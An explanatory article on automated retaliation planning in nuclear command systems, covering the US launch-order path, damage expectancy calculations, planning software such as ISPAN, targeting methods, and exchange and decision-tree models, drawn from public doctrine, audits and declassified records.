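# Automated retaliation planning in nuclear command systems: response options, launch on warning and damage thresholds

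## Nuclear command and the places where computers enter it

Automated retaliation planning is the use of computers to work out how a nuclear-armed state would strike back if attacked. They match weapons to targets, estimate what would survive an enemy attack, and help officers judge within minutes whether an attack is under way. In the United States, most of this work happens long before any crisis and produces a short list of prepared options for one person, the president.

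The purpose is deterrence, which *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) defines as preventing attack by ensuring that any aggressor would face unacceptable consequences. The threat has little effect if the aggressor can destroy the weapons needed to carry it out. Strategists therefore distinguish a first strike, which opens the nuclear exchange and may try to disarm the other side, from a second strike, which is retaliation with the weapons that survive. A state that is confident in its ability to retaliate has less reason to launch in haste, and its enemy has less to gain by striking first.

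The United States can trust some of its weapons more than others for a second strike. Its intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) sit in silos whose locations any enemy knows. Bombers can take off on a warning and turn back later. Submarines at sea are very hard to find and can wait, as long as an order can still reach them. That dependence on orders makes the command system a tempting target.

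Retaliation can be aimed at counterforce or countervalue targets. Counterforce targets are the enemy's military capabilities, such as missile silos, bomber and submarine bases, and command centres. Countervalue targets, in most writing on the subject, are cities and industry. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook, defines them more narrowly as industries, resources and institutions that contribute to the enemy's war effort. Its definition does not mention cities, although much industry is in them. Military targets are often hardened, buried or mobile, so counterforce requires many accurate weapons, while the softer countervalue targets require fewer and less accurate ones. Counterforce retaliation may also come too late, because silos that have already fired their missiles are empty.

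### Five functions

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the collection of people, procedures, sensors, computers and links that connects the president to these forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Pentagon assigns them five functions:

- **Situation monitoring:** collecting and assessing information about friendly and enemy forces and about events of interest.
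- **Planning:** developing and changing plans for the use of nuclear weapons.
- **Decision-making:** assessment, review and consultation when leaders consider using or moving the weapons.
- **Force direction:** putting decisions into effect, including decisions to stop an operation or disable a weapon.
- **Force management:** assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces.

All five are subject to a requirement that Cortino and Murphy call "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, in any conditions, and must never launch or detonate a weapon without one. These demands conflict because every lock that stops an unauthorised launch could also stop an authorised one.

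### The path of an order

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, gives the fullest public account of an American launch order. It draws on interviews with former officials, including General Robert Kehler, who once led Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear operations, and Greg Weaver, a former nuclear policy official on the Joint Staff.

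Preparation for a nuclear order starts years before anyone gives it. A president issues written guidance, or keeps a predecessor's, on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn the guidance into more detailed instructions. Military planners then select targets and match weapons to them, and lawyers check the results against the law of armed conflict. The options go into the "black book", which travels with the president in a briefcase called the "football". Jimmy Carter complained that the original war plans were too dense for a quick decision, and one military aide compared the simplified list that followed to a diner's breakfast menu. Planners update the options as potential targets change. If Russia dismantles some silos under a treaty, Weaver explained, planners remove those targets, and if it builds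 new ones, they may add them.

If Russia launches missiles, infrared satellites detect the heat of the engines almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to Strategic Command in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian warning organisation in Colorado. Radars can detect the missiles about ten minutes after launch, and they provide an independent check because they work on a different physical principle. Duty teams report to their commanders how confident they are. An emergency conference then begins with advisers, adds more senior officials and brings in the president last, although in a massive surprise attack the officers would probably bring the president in immediately.

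The head of Strategic Command would probably brief the options. The president can choose one, wait, or ask for something that is not in the book. Building a new option in a crisis is called adaptive planning. Former planners told Knight-Boyle that they could put together a strike with a few weapons relatively quickly, but not one with hundreds of weapons and entirely new objectives, partly because lawyers still have to review it. The president has sole authority to order a launch, and according to a separate Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but in the paper's assessment, doubts about legality would more probably lead to consultation and a changed order than to refusal.

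To order a launch, the president reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity but does not unlock the weapons. The Pentagon's command centre converts the order into an encrypted message, reportedly only about 150 characters long, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Crews compare the message's authentication codes with cards from their own safes. ICBM crews then enter the plan's number into their launch computers, which assign the missiles their targets, and turn their keys at the set time. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and two crews are enough to launch them all, even if the other three refuse. ICBMs can launch within about two minutes of the order's arrival and submarine missiles within about fifteen, and neither can be recalled after launch.

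The conversation would move more slowly if the president started it without any warning of attack. Kehler said that as commander he would first have asked why the president was asking about nuclear weapons at all. The command centre would have time to ask this, but not if the country were under attack.

### Other nuclear states

Public information about nuclear command is mostly about the American system. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Russia's system as broadly similar, a vast Cold War network under a single decision-maker. Russia's defence minister and chief of the general staff reportedly have briefcases like the president's, and outside analysts disagree on whether the president can order a launch without them. In the United Kingdom, the prime minister decides whether to use nuclear weapons. These are all on submarines, and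 each new prime minister writes sealed letters telling the submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

China's forces answer to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that Xi Jinping chairs. According to Saltini and colleagues, China's NC3 is much simpler than the American system, and China can adopt new technology faster because it has little Cold War hardware to replace. They describe India's Nuclear Command Authority as having two tiers, a Political Council under the prime minister and an Executive Council that supports it. In Pakistan, as of July 2025, a National Command Authority under the prime minister held the formal power, with the Strategic Plans Division as the working authority. Both countries keep their command hubs close to their political centres, which raises the worry that a single strike could cut off the leadership. Very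 little is certain about North Korea's arrangements, which a 2019 overview from the Nautilus Institute classed as hard to assess. Each of these states faces the question of how far to concentrate the power to launch, which Wellerstein (2019) discusses for all nine nuclear powers in *NC3 Decision Making*.

### Where the computing is

Computers entered nuclear command through warning systems. In the late 1950s an American air-defence system called SAGE used one of the first computer networks to link its control centres to interceptor aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles. The Department of Defense describes the present warning process in four steps. Sensors detect and identify events (surveillance). Analysts and machines combine the data with intelligence (correlation). Automated displays present the result, and staff confirm it by voice with the sensor sites (warning). Finally, the commander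 of NORAD judges whether the information is valid and how probable an attack is (assessment). This last step is explicitly a human judgement, but it is based on information that software has already sorted and displayed.

Planners use computers more heavily and under far less time pressure. Engineers build numerical models of individual targets, calculate how each structure would respond to nuclear explosions over a wide range of yields, and store the result as a "vulnerability number" in a Defense Intelligence Agency database. Planners combine that number with a weapon's yield, accuracy and reliability to estimate the chance that a strike will do the intended damage.

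Decision-support software comes between warning and planning. It merges sensor data, intelligence and information on a country's own forces into a single picture and helps commanders compare courses of action. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, said that artificial intelligence would speed up this work but people would still make the decision.

Computers also encrypt the order, authenticate it, and find a working route for it when some of the links have been lost. Saltini and colleagues argue that people are already too slow to route messages under attack. A fault in the message system would most probably stop a real order from getting through, which weakens deterrence, while a fault in the warning system could lead a president to give an unwarranted order.

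### What "automation" can mean

People who worry about automated nuclear war and people who build planning software often use the same word for quite different arrangements.

One is advance calculation, in which a computer helps to produce an option that officers, lawyers and political leaders can examine for months. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-72* (2020), the American doctrine for nuclear operations, argues that this lets planners assess both an option's effectiveness and its unintended consequences before anyone has to use it. U.S. Air Force doctrine adds that the analysis can be done without the time pressure of a crisis. But the war may not resemble the plan. Kehler ran exercises on scenarios outside the planning guidance because he had seen, after the attacks of September 2001, how comfortable people had been planning for what they expected.

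Advice during a crisis is another matter. The machine assesses the situation or proposes a response while events are moving, and a person decides.

Once leaders have enabled an automatic retaliation system, it can issue or transmit a launch order without any further human decision. As officials describe it, no part of the American launch path works this way.

The formal distinction between advice and automatic retaliation becomes less clear when a president has only minutes to decide. In the Russian launch example, suppose the software projects the missiles' paths onto American silos and the warning centres report high confidence. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a researcher at Princeton, estimated in an interview, BloombergQuint's *Trump and the Nuclear Football* (2017), that the briefing might last half a minute and leave the president no more than six minutes to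 deliberate. That is too little time to examine the sensor data, check the model that projected the tracks or draw up a large new plan. The president has a menu of options, some advice and a deadline, nearly all based on the same computer-generated picture of the attack. Writing in 2018, Blair compared a president in this position to the conductor of a runaway train. The president still makes the decision, but if almost any president would approve a launch after seeing that picture, the launch depends much more on the picture than on the president, and a false alarm that produced the same picture would lead to a launch as easily as a real attack.

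Blair feared that almost any president, frightened and facing a deadline, would approve a launch on warning. The Congressional Research Service reports the opposing view that the president can wait for better information, and that neither the president nor the advisers would be likely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. Submarines might survive to retaliate later, and so might bombers that had already left their bases. The president is free to wait, but that doesn't show what a president would do under such pressure. No American president is known to have faced this decision, so the record can't settle the disagreement.

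A system is still giving advice if the person who receives it has the time and some independent information to reject it. Without these, the human decision becomes a formality. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, warns that leaders may not know which parts of their information came from a machine, and so may not know what to doubt.

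### What the public can know

Declassified papers are the strongest evidence, but they are old. A collection from the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute, includes a 1975 study by the research organisation RAND that put the time from a president's decision to Minuteman missiles reaching high altitude at about seven minutes. Official doctrine and handbooks are more recent but describe how the system should work. Pentagon testers and congressional auditors publish some findings on performance, cost and delay. Former officials speak from experience, but their secrecy obligations limit what they can say.

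The rest is inference, some of it weakly supported. Saltini and colleagues call it "reasonable to assume" that the push to bring artificial intelligence into NC3 is already under way, and they point to partnerships between AI companies and the American nuclear weapons laboratories. The partnerships are public, but it is a guess that work at the laboratories extends to command systems.

The president's guidance, the contents of the black book and the target lists are secret, although Congress receives an unclassified description of the guidance. Sources disagree even about some physical facts. Cortino and Murphy write that one of the four E-4B airborne command posts is always in the air, but according to the Department of Defense handbook they cite, one is always ready to take off within minutes. Knight-Boyle writes that the football contains secure communications equipment, but according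 to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, it contains only war plans and options.

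## Damage expectancy: how planning software scores a strike

Before an option goes into the president's black book, planners judge it mainly by its damage expectancy, the calculated probability that an attack does the intended level of damage to a target. Strategic Command set out the calculation in SI 526-01, a June 2020 instruction on how the armed services should test their nuclear weapons and report the results. The Nautilus Institute obtained a redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, Hayes (2026) reproduces the formula and argues that the method may give commanders and presidents too much confidence that a strike would go as planned.

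### The formula

Damage expectancy is the probability that the weapon arrives multiplied by the probability that it does the required damage if it arrives. The probability of arrival is also a product, of four terms.

Damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

Probability of arrival = prelaunch survival × weapon system reliability × probability to penetrate × (1 − probability of clipping terrain)

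- **Prelaunch survival** is the chance that the weapon still exists when the time comes to launch it. For a missile in a silo it could be close to one in a first strike and far lower after a ride-out.
- **Weapon system reliability** is the chance that the warhead detonates at or over its aim point, leaving aside anything the enemy does.
- **Probability to penetrate** is the chance of getting past the enemy's defences.
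- **Probability of clipping terrain** has no definition in the instruction. Hayes infers that it is the chance of the ground getting in the way of the flight path, which would matter most for low-flying cruise missiles.

Small weaknesses add up quickly in a product like this. Four factors of 0.95 give an arrival probability of only 0.81.

The probability of damage depends on the weapon's yield, the height at which it explodes, its accuracy, the size and hardness of the target, and the distance between the target and the aim point. Planners measure accuracy by circular error probable, the radius of the circle within which half the warheads should fall. For hardness, they use the vulnerability code from the Defense Intelligence Agency's database. Hayes quotes a 1987 Air Force explanation of the code's three parts: a number for how hard the target is, a letter for the kind of force that damages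 it, and a digit from 0 to 9 for how much the duration of the blast matters. Duration matters because a larger weapon produces a longer push, and some structures that survive a short push give way under a long one.

The inputs differ a good deal in quality. Estimates of reliability and accuracy come from tests, including flights with mock warheads, and the services must test enough weapons each year to detect a decline of a given size. Test flights cannot measure prelaunch survival or penetration in the same way, because both depend on what the enemy does. Target hardness is an intelligence estimate.

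GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (1991), a fact sheet by the audit office of Congress, explains that a damage expectancy of 60 per cent means a 60 per cent chance of damaging any eligible target to the level set in the guidance. In the other 40 per cent of cases, the damage could be anything from slightly too little to none.

### One weapon, two weapons and an order

Suppose a weapon has a 0.85 chance of arriving and a 0.90 chance of doing the required damage if it arrives (all numbers in this example are invented). Its damage expectancy is 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765. If that is too low, planners can aim a second weapon at the same target, and the attack then fails only if both weapons fail. Each has a 0.235 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.235 × 0.235, or about 0.055, and damage expectancy rises to about 0.945.

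Independence is a strong assumption because two missiles of the same type may share a fault, and a fault can take a whole class of weapons out of service. In 1990, for example, the United States removed the Short-Range Attack Missile from its alert bombers because of doubts about the safety of the ageing warheads. Planners can reduce this risk by "cross-targeting", or assigning weapons from different delivery systems to the same high-priority target.

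Cross-targeting does not help if the order never arrives. If there is a 0.90 chance that the order reaches both crews in time, and it otherwise reaches neither, the two-weapon score falls from 0.945 to about 0.85.

| Weapons on the target | Damage expectancy by the formula | With a shared 0.90 chance that the order arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.945 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.987 | 0.89 |
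| 4 | 0.997 | 0.90 |

Extra weapons can make up for a failed engine but not for an order that never arrives, so the last column cannot exceed 0.90 however many weapons planners add. The score drops mainly because all the crews miss the order together. If each crew had a separate 0.90 chance of receiving it, two weapons would still score about 0.90.

### Hayes's criticism

SI 526-01 requires the services to estimate "command and control procedures" reliability, the probability that crews receive a valid order and do everything necessary, within the time limit, to commit the weapon. The estimate covers each step from transmission to release, including decoding, authentication and unlocking. But the instruction states that the figure is for identifying deficiencies and trends and is not used to calculate weapon reliability. It doesn't appear elsewhere in the arrival formula either. Hayes gives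 the example of a missile with a reliability of 0.90 whose crew has a 0.85 chance of receiving and acting on a valid order. The chance of getting a working weapon from that crew is about 0.77, but the plan uses 0.90.

Strategic Command also grades the radio links that would let an aircraft launch the ICBMs if ground control failed. It rates connectivity of 99 per cent green and anything below 96 per cent red. Hayes found nothing in the instruction to show how a drop from green to red would change any other number. Each service chooses its own method for estimating command reliability, subject to Strategic Command's approval, so the results may not be comparable.

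Leaving command out of the score is reasonable when a planner is comparing two weapons that depend equally on the same presidential order. The planner wants to know what each weapon would do if the order were given, and multiplying both scores by 0.90 doesn't change which is better. The omission is harder to defend when the weapons depend on different links, as a submarine and a missile silo do, because it could then change the choice. It is indefensible if a leader mistakes the score for the chance that the whole operation succeeds.

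It is also unclear what probability of staying connected should go into the formula. Hayes draws on Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, who argued in 1987 that nobody could calculate a meaningful single probability for a nuclear war, because links would fail, recover and fail again as aircraft moved out of range, generators ran out of fuel and explosions disturbed the atmosphere. If Carter was right, using a peacetime figure would make the score look more complete without making it much more accurate. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not once lost contact with the nuclear forces in 27 months, and that he could not really explain why, but the system was not under attack during that time. Hayes would prefer separate estimates for different states of attack, which would avoid some of Carter's objection.

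Hayes's further suggestion, that these figures create an illusion of control that could push a president towards action, is conjecture. According to GAO, planners included damage expectancy in their briefings to the Joint Staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, but a president with six minutes to decide may never see it. The narrower criticism is sound, because the official score is the probability of success if the order gets through, and there is no public figure for the probability that it does.

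### The software

Computers have done these calculations since the 1960s, when the Strategic War Planning System was first used to build the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the Cold War name for the American nuclear war plan. In 1991 each plan took about 18 months to build, and a new one took effect every October. Staff could make minor changes during the year, but larger ones had to wait for the next plan because officials feared that adding them would make the current one unworkable.

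That timetable suited a single, slowly changing enemy. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the targets and the American forces changed quickly, and a study that began in 1992 recommended what planners called the "Living SIOP". U.S. Strategic Command (1994) described it in a requirements document for the new software. Planners would handle small changes to the targets through continuous maintenance and major changes in forces through a revision, and only new guidance would require a full round of planning. The redesign would also substantially reduce the existing code, which ran to about 20 million lines, move work from an IBM mainframe to workstations, and support adaptive planning for any part of the world. The command warned that in a fast-changing situation, planners would have to use the tools in ways their designers might not have foreseen.

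The successor is the Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network (ISPAN), which has two parts. The Mission Planning and Analysis System builds the nuclear plans, and a web-based system lets staffs in different commands work together on options in a crisis. *Battle management working to improve nuclear scenario planning* (Welsh, 2014) reported that some of the nuclear planning software still dated from the 1980s. *Government as the Integrator of a Large-Scale Modernization Effort* (Swanson, Forbes and Roth, 2016) put the cost of the modernisation at $162 million and counted 15 tools in the nuclear planning part alone. The government chose to integrate the contractors' components itself, although the only advice the engineers could find was that this approach never works.

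ISPAN had 17 applications from five contractors, according to Newell in *Battle Management tests USSTRATCOM deterrence software*. The applications have to work together, and developers had been testing them on simulated and sanitised data. The program office therefore built a secure facility where contractors could test unfinished software on real classified data and find faults earlier.

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, judges whether a system is "effective", meaning that users can do their jobs with it, and "suitable", which covers matters such as reliability, training and upkeep. DOT&E's *Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network (ISPAN)* reported adequate performance from the system's nuclear planning part in 2007, but found an early version of the collaborative part neither effective nor suitable. A year later DOT&E found that developers had fixed those problems.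 In 2012 testers examined a newer version of the collaborative part, which DOT&E's *ISPAN* rated effective but not suitable. The faults included poor training, software deficiencies and security vulnerabilities, two of them in the most serious category. During the test, a maintenance contractor working on a network switch accidentally disconnected the system, which stayed down for 48 minutes.

An outage of that length would matter far more to staff building an option in a crisis than to planners with months to work. But tests of this kind can't show whether the damage scores are right, because a program can run perfectly and still multiply bad estimates.

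The Air Force has since folded both parts of ISPAN and four other programs into the Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System (SMPES). The four include software for adaptive planning at mobile command sites and a display that would give leaders response options during an emergency, so SMPES now covers the slow work of preparing options as well as some of the work of presenting them quickly. HigherGov's *Strategic Mission Planning & Execution System (SMPES)*, a budget-tracking page, lists a request of $75.2 million to develop the system in fiscal year 2026.

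### How weapons get their targets

In GAO's account, planners started with the Defense Intelligence Agency's database of potential targets and picked out the installations that fitted their guidance. A computer model then placed the aim points to let the lowest-yield weapon do the required damage. One aim point could cover several installations.

Planners next matched weapons to aim points, considering each weapon's range, yield, accuracy and speed of delivery and each target's location and hardness. They kept all the targets of any one missile or bomber within a single attack option, so that ordering one option wouldn't use up weapons that another needed. Then they worked out routes and timing. Nuclear explosions can destroy or disturb other incoming weapons, so planners adjusted launch times and aircraft speeds to keep weapons away from each other's explosions. Finally, another model calculated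 the damage expectancy of each option as a whole, leaving out mobile targets.

GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (2012) found a similar sequence two decades later. Planners still chose weapons by balancing national guidance, weapon data, target characteristics and their own analysis. However, the Pentagon did not show GAO's auditors the war plan or the main guidance documents.

A 1994 U.S. Strategic Command document listed various measures of a plan's quality but did not try to combine them into one function for a computer to maximise. Their weights depended on the situation, and the document left the trade-offs to the planners' judgement. AFCEA's *Collaboration Enables Strategic Missions*, an undated trade-press article, gives the software a larger role. It describes ISPAN as generating several courses of action, with estimates of success, collateral damage, resources and time, from which commanders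 choose. Even so, the software only supports the decision, and the people who set the inputs and the damage criteria still have a large influence on which options look good.

### How a required score multiplies weapons

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs sets the damage criteria. If one weapon is not expected to meet the specified level, planners can assign more. If each weapon has a damage expectancy of *p* and failures are independent, *n* weapons have a combined score of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With the invented weapon above, a requirement of 0.75 takes one weapon, 0.90 takes two, 0.95 takes three and 0.99 takes four. Planners can assign only whole weapons, so raising the requirement from 0.94 to 0.95 increases the number needed for each such target from two to three.

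A new estimate of hardness can have the same effect without anyone changing the requirement. Suppose analysts decide the target is harder than they had thought and cut the probability of damage from 0.90 to 0.70. One weapon now scores about 0.60 and two score about 0.84, so meeting a requirement of 0.90 takes three weapons instead of two. A thousand such targets would require a thousand extra warheads.

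The inputs did change in a similar way, though not necessarily with those results. GAO reported that estimates of the hardness of some Soviet targets had changed several times, only once because the Soviets had actually hardened them. The other changes came from weapons-effects tests, computer studies and new intelligence. GAO thought the military could judge a lower score to be a reason for more or better weapons.

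GAO called the relationship between targeting and the size of the arsenal indirect, and repeated that finding in 2012. In 1991, no attack option had a required overall score, and planners were mainly deciding how to use the weapons they had. But GAO also judged that stated force requirements would quite likely rise if scores fell to levels that planners and policymakers found unacceptable. It noted that planners tended to be conservative because they wanted to be sure of meeting their objectives. The score is calculated by multiplying factors together, so cautious assumptions about several of them can make a force look much weaker than it is.

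### Fire, fallout and other omissions

A nuclear explosion releases much of its energy as heat and can start fires far from the point of burst. But according to the 1987 Air Force explanation, the letter in the vulnerability code covers only three causes of damage: the pressure of the blast, the force of the wind behind it, and cratering. Because the code leaves out fire, a strike on a factory that withstood the blast and then burned down would count as a failure, or as a success only by luck. SI 526-01 still names this system as its measure of hardness, although classified versions of the system may have changed since 1987.

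Fire damage is harder to predict than blast damage because it depends on the weather and on what a building contains. A planner who wants to be certain of destroying a target can therefore argue that leaving fire out is cautious. But leaving it out makes the predicted destruction too small, which is reckless when estimating how many people a strike would kill. It can also lead planners to send a second weapon to a target that the first would have burned.

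The formula also leaves out fallout, so a strike with a higher score can kill more people. Explosions at ground level do more damage to buried targets but spread much more fallout.

Planners give some consideration to civilian harm. In 1991, limits on collateral damage could keep an important installation out of an option. The U.S. Air Force budget document *Integrated Strategic Planning & Analysis Network* (2019) listed "Enhanced Consequences Analysis" among the planned improvements to the software. This analysis is separate from damage expectancy, and its public description is too short to show whether it includes fire.

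The formula also has no term for whether a target is still worth hitting, so destroying an empty silo gets the same score as destroying a full one.

A model built outside government gives some idea of the scale of what is missing. In 2001 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, modelled the war plan from published information. Its *Attacking Russia's Nuclear Forces* simulated a large American strike on nuclear-related military targets only, avoiding heavily populated areas. The simulated attack used 1,289 warheads and caused 11 to 17 million casualties, including 8 to 12 million deaths.

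Most of the danger to civilians came from attacking missile silos, so NRDC simulated that part of the attack under 288 combinations of month, wind, shelter and the share of each weapon's yield that came from fission, which produces the fallout. If nobody took shelter, fallout killed between 3.2 and 17.6 million people. If everyone stayed inside houses or larger buildings for at least two days, it killed between 0.8 and 3.8 million. The warheads and targets were the same in every run, so the damage expectancy against the silos did not change with the death toll.

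NRDC also found the diminishing returns that the formula predicts. Adding 360 warheads to the silo attack would have severely damaged only seven more silos.

NRDC had not seen the real plan, so it chose the weapons and aim points itself and took its hardness figures from a 1989 NATO handbook. Its totals are therefore estimates, for arsenals that have since changed. But its finding about fallout depends much less on those choices. The number of civilians killed varies with wind and shelter, neither of which affects the score.

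## Retaliation trees: planned responses and their branches

Damage expectancy is a measure of a single strike, but a president choosing a response also has to consider what the enemy will do next. A retaliation tree is a branching set of planned responses, each matched to a kind of attack and followed by the enemy's possible next moves. The phrase is a description rather than an official term, and American planners write instead of options, plans and courses of action.

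The simplest retaliation plan is a menu, a list of prepared strikes that a president can order. A decision tree also links the strikes to events, with one option to consider if the attack hits only missile fields and another if it hits cities. A game tree continues through the enemy's reply, the reply to that, and so on until one side stops. To solve a game tree, a planner has to put a value on every way the war could end and make an assumption about how the enemy chooses. The president's black book, as former officials describe it, is mostly a menu. Game trees are used in models that analysts run in peacetime.

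### From one plan to many

The first integrated American war plan, SIOP-62, gave a president very little choice. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) describes it as essentially one massive strike on military and urban-industrial targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. John F. Kennedy received a briefing on the plan in September 1961, and the briefing text survives as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961).

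Planners began with more than 80,000 potential targets, cut them to 3,729 installations and covered those with 1,060 aim points. The plan's 14 options differed in how long American forces had had to prepare, not in what the Soviet Union had done, so none offered a smaller response to a smaller attack. Option 1 launched the alert force of 1,004 missiles and aircraft with 1,685 weapons, which was about all the United States could count on after 15 minutes' warning. Option 14 launched 2,244 missiles and aircraft with 3,267 weapons after at least 14 hours of preparation.

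Kennedy could order the plan as retaliation or as a pre-emptive strike, and the missiles had alternate targets for the two cases. He could spare the countries of Eastern Europe, except for their air defences. He could also order that no weapon be aimed directly at a city. But the Joint Chiefs warned of "grave risks" in carrying out only part of a plan "designed for execution as a whole". The early weapons would open corridors through Soviet defences for the aircraft behind them, so cancelling some strikes would endanger others. Most of the weapons held back might not survive for later use. Once the order had gone out, planners had no effective way to rework the plan quickly.

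Top commanders and White House scientists objected to the scale of destruction in the plan, according to the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007), and the plan appalled Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense. Under the Kennedy administration's influence, it became a set of five major options, according to the Archive's collection on the Nixon years. A president could now choose between attacks, but all of them were enormous. A 1964 Joint Staff review obtained by the National Security Archive (2018) still included an option to destroy the Soviet Union as a "viable" society.

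In January 1974 Richard Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242, which directed planners to prepare more limited strikes that might end a war early and at a low level of conflict. These options would let a president answer a small attack with a small strike and keep the rest of the force in reserve as a threat.

Ronald Reagan's first full briefing on the war plan, in February 1982, listed nuclear forces, conventional forces, economic and industrial sites, and the Soviet leadership as targets, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*. Striking the leadership makes it harder to keep a war limited, because someone on the other side has to be alive and in contact with the forces to order a halt.

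After the Cold War, adaptive planning let a president ask for a strike that nobody had prepared. The list of possible enemies also grew. *The Matrix of Deterrence* (Kristensen 2001) reports that Strategic Command put China back into the plan in 1998, after a 16-year gap. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the command dropped the SIOP name in 2003 because the single plan had become "a family of plans". The Federation's *US Nuclear War Plan Updated Amidst Nuclear Policy Review* explains that a later version placed the nuclear options alongside conventional strikes, cyber operations and missile defence.

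### How exchange models fight a war

To compare the branches of a tree, analysts need to estimate how each one ends. They do this with an exchange model, which calculates what each side loses in a two-sided nuclear war and what survives to retaliate.

The Lambda Corporation built an early nuclear exchange model, Code 50, for the Pentagon's systems analysis office. *The Theoretical Basis of the Code 50 Nuclear Exchange Model* (Hillerman, 1971) describes how it worked. The model grouped each side's weapons and cities into at most 48 types and allowed up to three strikes, alternating between the sides. For each strike, it calculated how many weapons had survived so far, how many launched successfully, and how many got past the defences. It then allocated them to targets to do the most damage, which carried over into the next strike.

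Code 50's user chose which side attacked first and whether each of the first two strikes targeted weapons or cities. The third strike always targeted cities. These choices gave eight possible patterns for a three-strike war, not counting variations in how many weapons each side held back. The model did not explain why the war started. It also assumed that attackers knew exactly how many of their own weapons had survived, which would be difficult to determine during a nuclear war.

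Donelson (1975), in *An Aggregated Model of a Two-Sided Nuclear War*, left more of the choice to the mathematics. Country A has *n* warheads and strikes first. It aims *x* of them at country B's economy and the other *n* − *x* at B's missile launchers. B then retaliates with whatever is left. A wants the largest possible difference between the damage to B and the damage to itself, and B wants the smallest, which makes this a "max-min" problem:

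A chooses *x* to maximise: damage to B from *x* warheads − damage to A from B's surviving warheads

B's best response is to fire everything it has left at A's economy, because each extra warhead does A more harm. Only *x* is then unknown, and the computer finds it by trying every value.

Donelson modelled a Soviet first strike with 3,000 one-megaton warheads against a United States with 2,100 launchers carrying five warheads each. The Soviet missiles were too inaccurate to destroy many silos, so the best allocation was to aim all 3,000 warheads at the American economy. The United States lost 69 per cent of its economic output and the Soviet Union lost 84 per cent.

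Greater accuracy and a larger arsenal led the attacker to target the launchers. In another pair of runs, with more accurate missiles, an attacker with 3,000 warheads still ignored the launchers and lost 82 per cent of its economy in the retaliation. With 5,000, it aimed one warhead at each of the 2,100 launchers and the rest at the defender's economy, and its own loss fell to 67 per cent. The defender lost 69 per cent in both runs. A limited attack on the launchers would have reduced the attacker's loss very little. By the model's formula, cutting the retaliation from 7,350 working warheads to 6,350 lowers the damage only from 82 to 80 per cent, because the remaining warheads are still more than enough to wreck the largest industrial centres.

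These results depend on some large assumptions. Donelson, who also used the model to test launch on warning, had no unclassified damage data for the Soviet economy and made what the paper calls a crude estimate. The choice of what to maximise matters even more. In the first run above, the Soviet Union comes out about $188 billion ahead, despite losing 84 per cent of its economy, because the larger American economy lost more dollars. The calculation leaves out deaths, and it is hard to imagine a Soviet leader regarding that war as a success.

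Donelson allowed for chance in the weapons' performance. In one example, the standard deviation of the result was only 11 per cent of its expected size. But the paper separates this uncertainty from uncertainty about the other side's intentions, which it describes as harder to treat mathematically. B never considers stopping, or sparing A's cities in the hope that A will spare B's remaining cities.

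### Solving a small tree backwards

Donelson solved for B's retaliation first and then for A's attack. In this method, called backward induction, the analyst starts at the end of the tree, works out what the last player would do, assigns a value to that choice, and moves back a step. A small enough tree can be solved this way by hand.

Suppose a country has suffered a limited nuclear attack. Its leader can do nothing further or order a limited reply. The values below are invented, and they stand for additional losses in whatever terms the leader cares about. No reply costs 20. A limited reply costs 10 if the enemy then stops and 100 if it escalates. If *p* is the chance that the enemy stops:

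Expected cost of a limited reply = 10*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 − 90*p*

The reply is better only if its expected loss is less than 20, which requires *p* to exceed 80/90, or about 0.89. If an adviser puts the chance of stopping at 0.90, the expected loss is 19 and the strike is the better option under the tree. At 0.85, the expected loss is 23.5 and doing nothing is better.

No one could justify choosing 0.90 over 0.85, because two nuclear states have never fought a limited nuclear war and there is no record from which to estimate the figure. The estimated losses are no more certain, and they also change the threshold.

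| Cost of no reply | Cost if the enemy escalates | Chance of stopping needed to favour a reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.99 |

An adviser may sincerely think that failing to reply would ruin the country's alliances, and so raise the first number from 20 to 30, which makes the strike look sensible even at 0.80. Another may sincerely think that escalation would end the country's existence and weight it so heavily that almost any reply looks reckless.

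A full game tree would replace *p* with estimates of the enemy's own losses. If the enemy would lose 30 by stopping and 50 by escalating, planners would expect it to stop, and their own side would lose 10 after a limited reply. If planners had the two estimates reversed, the enemy would escalate and their own side would lose 100 after the same reply. The full tree still depends on a guess, which may be harder to notice because a predicted move looks more certain than a probability.

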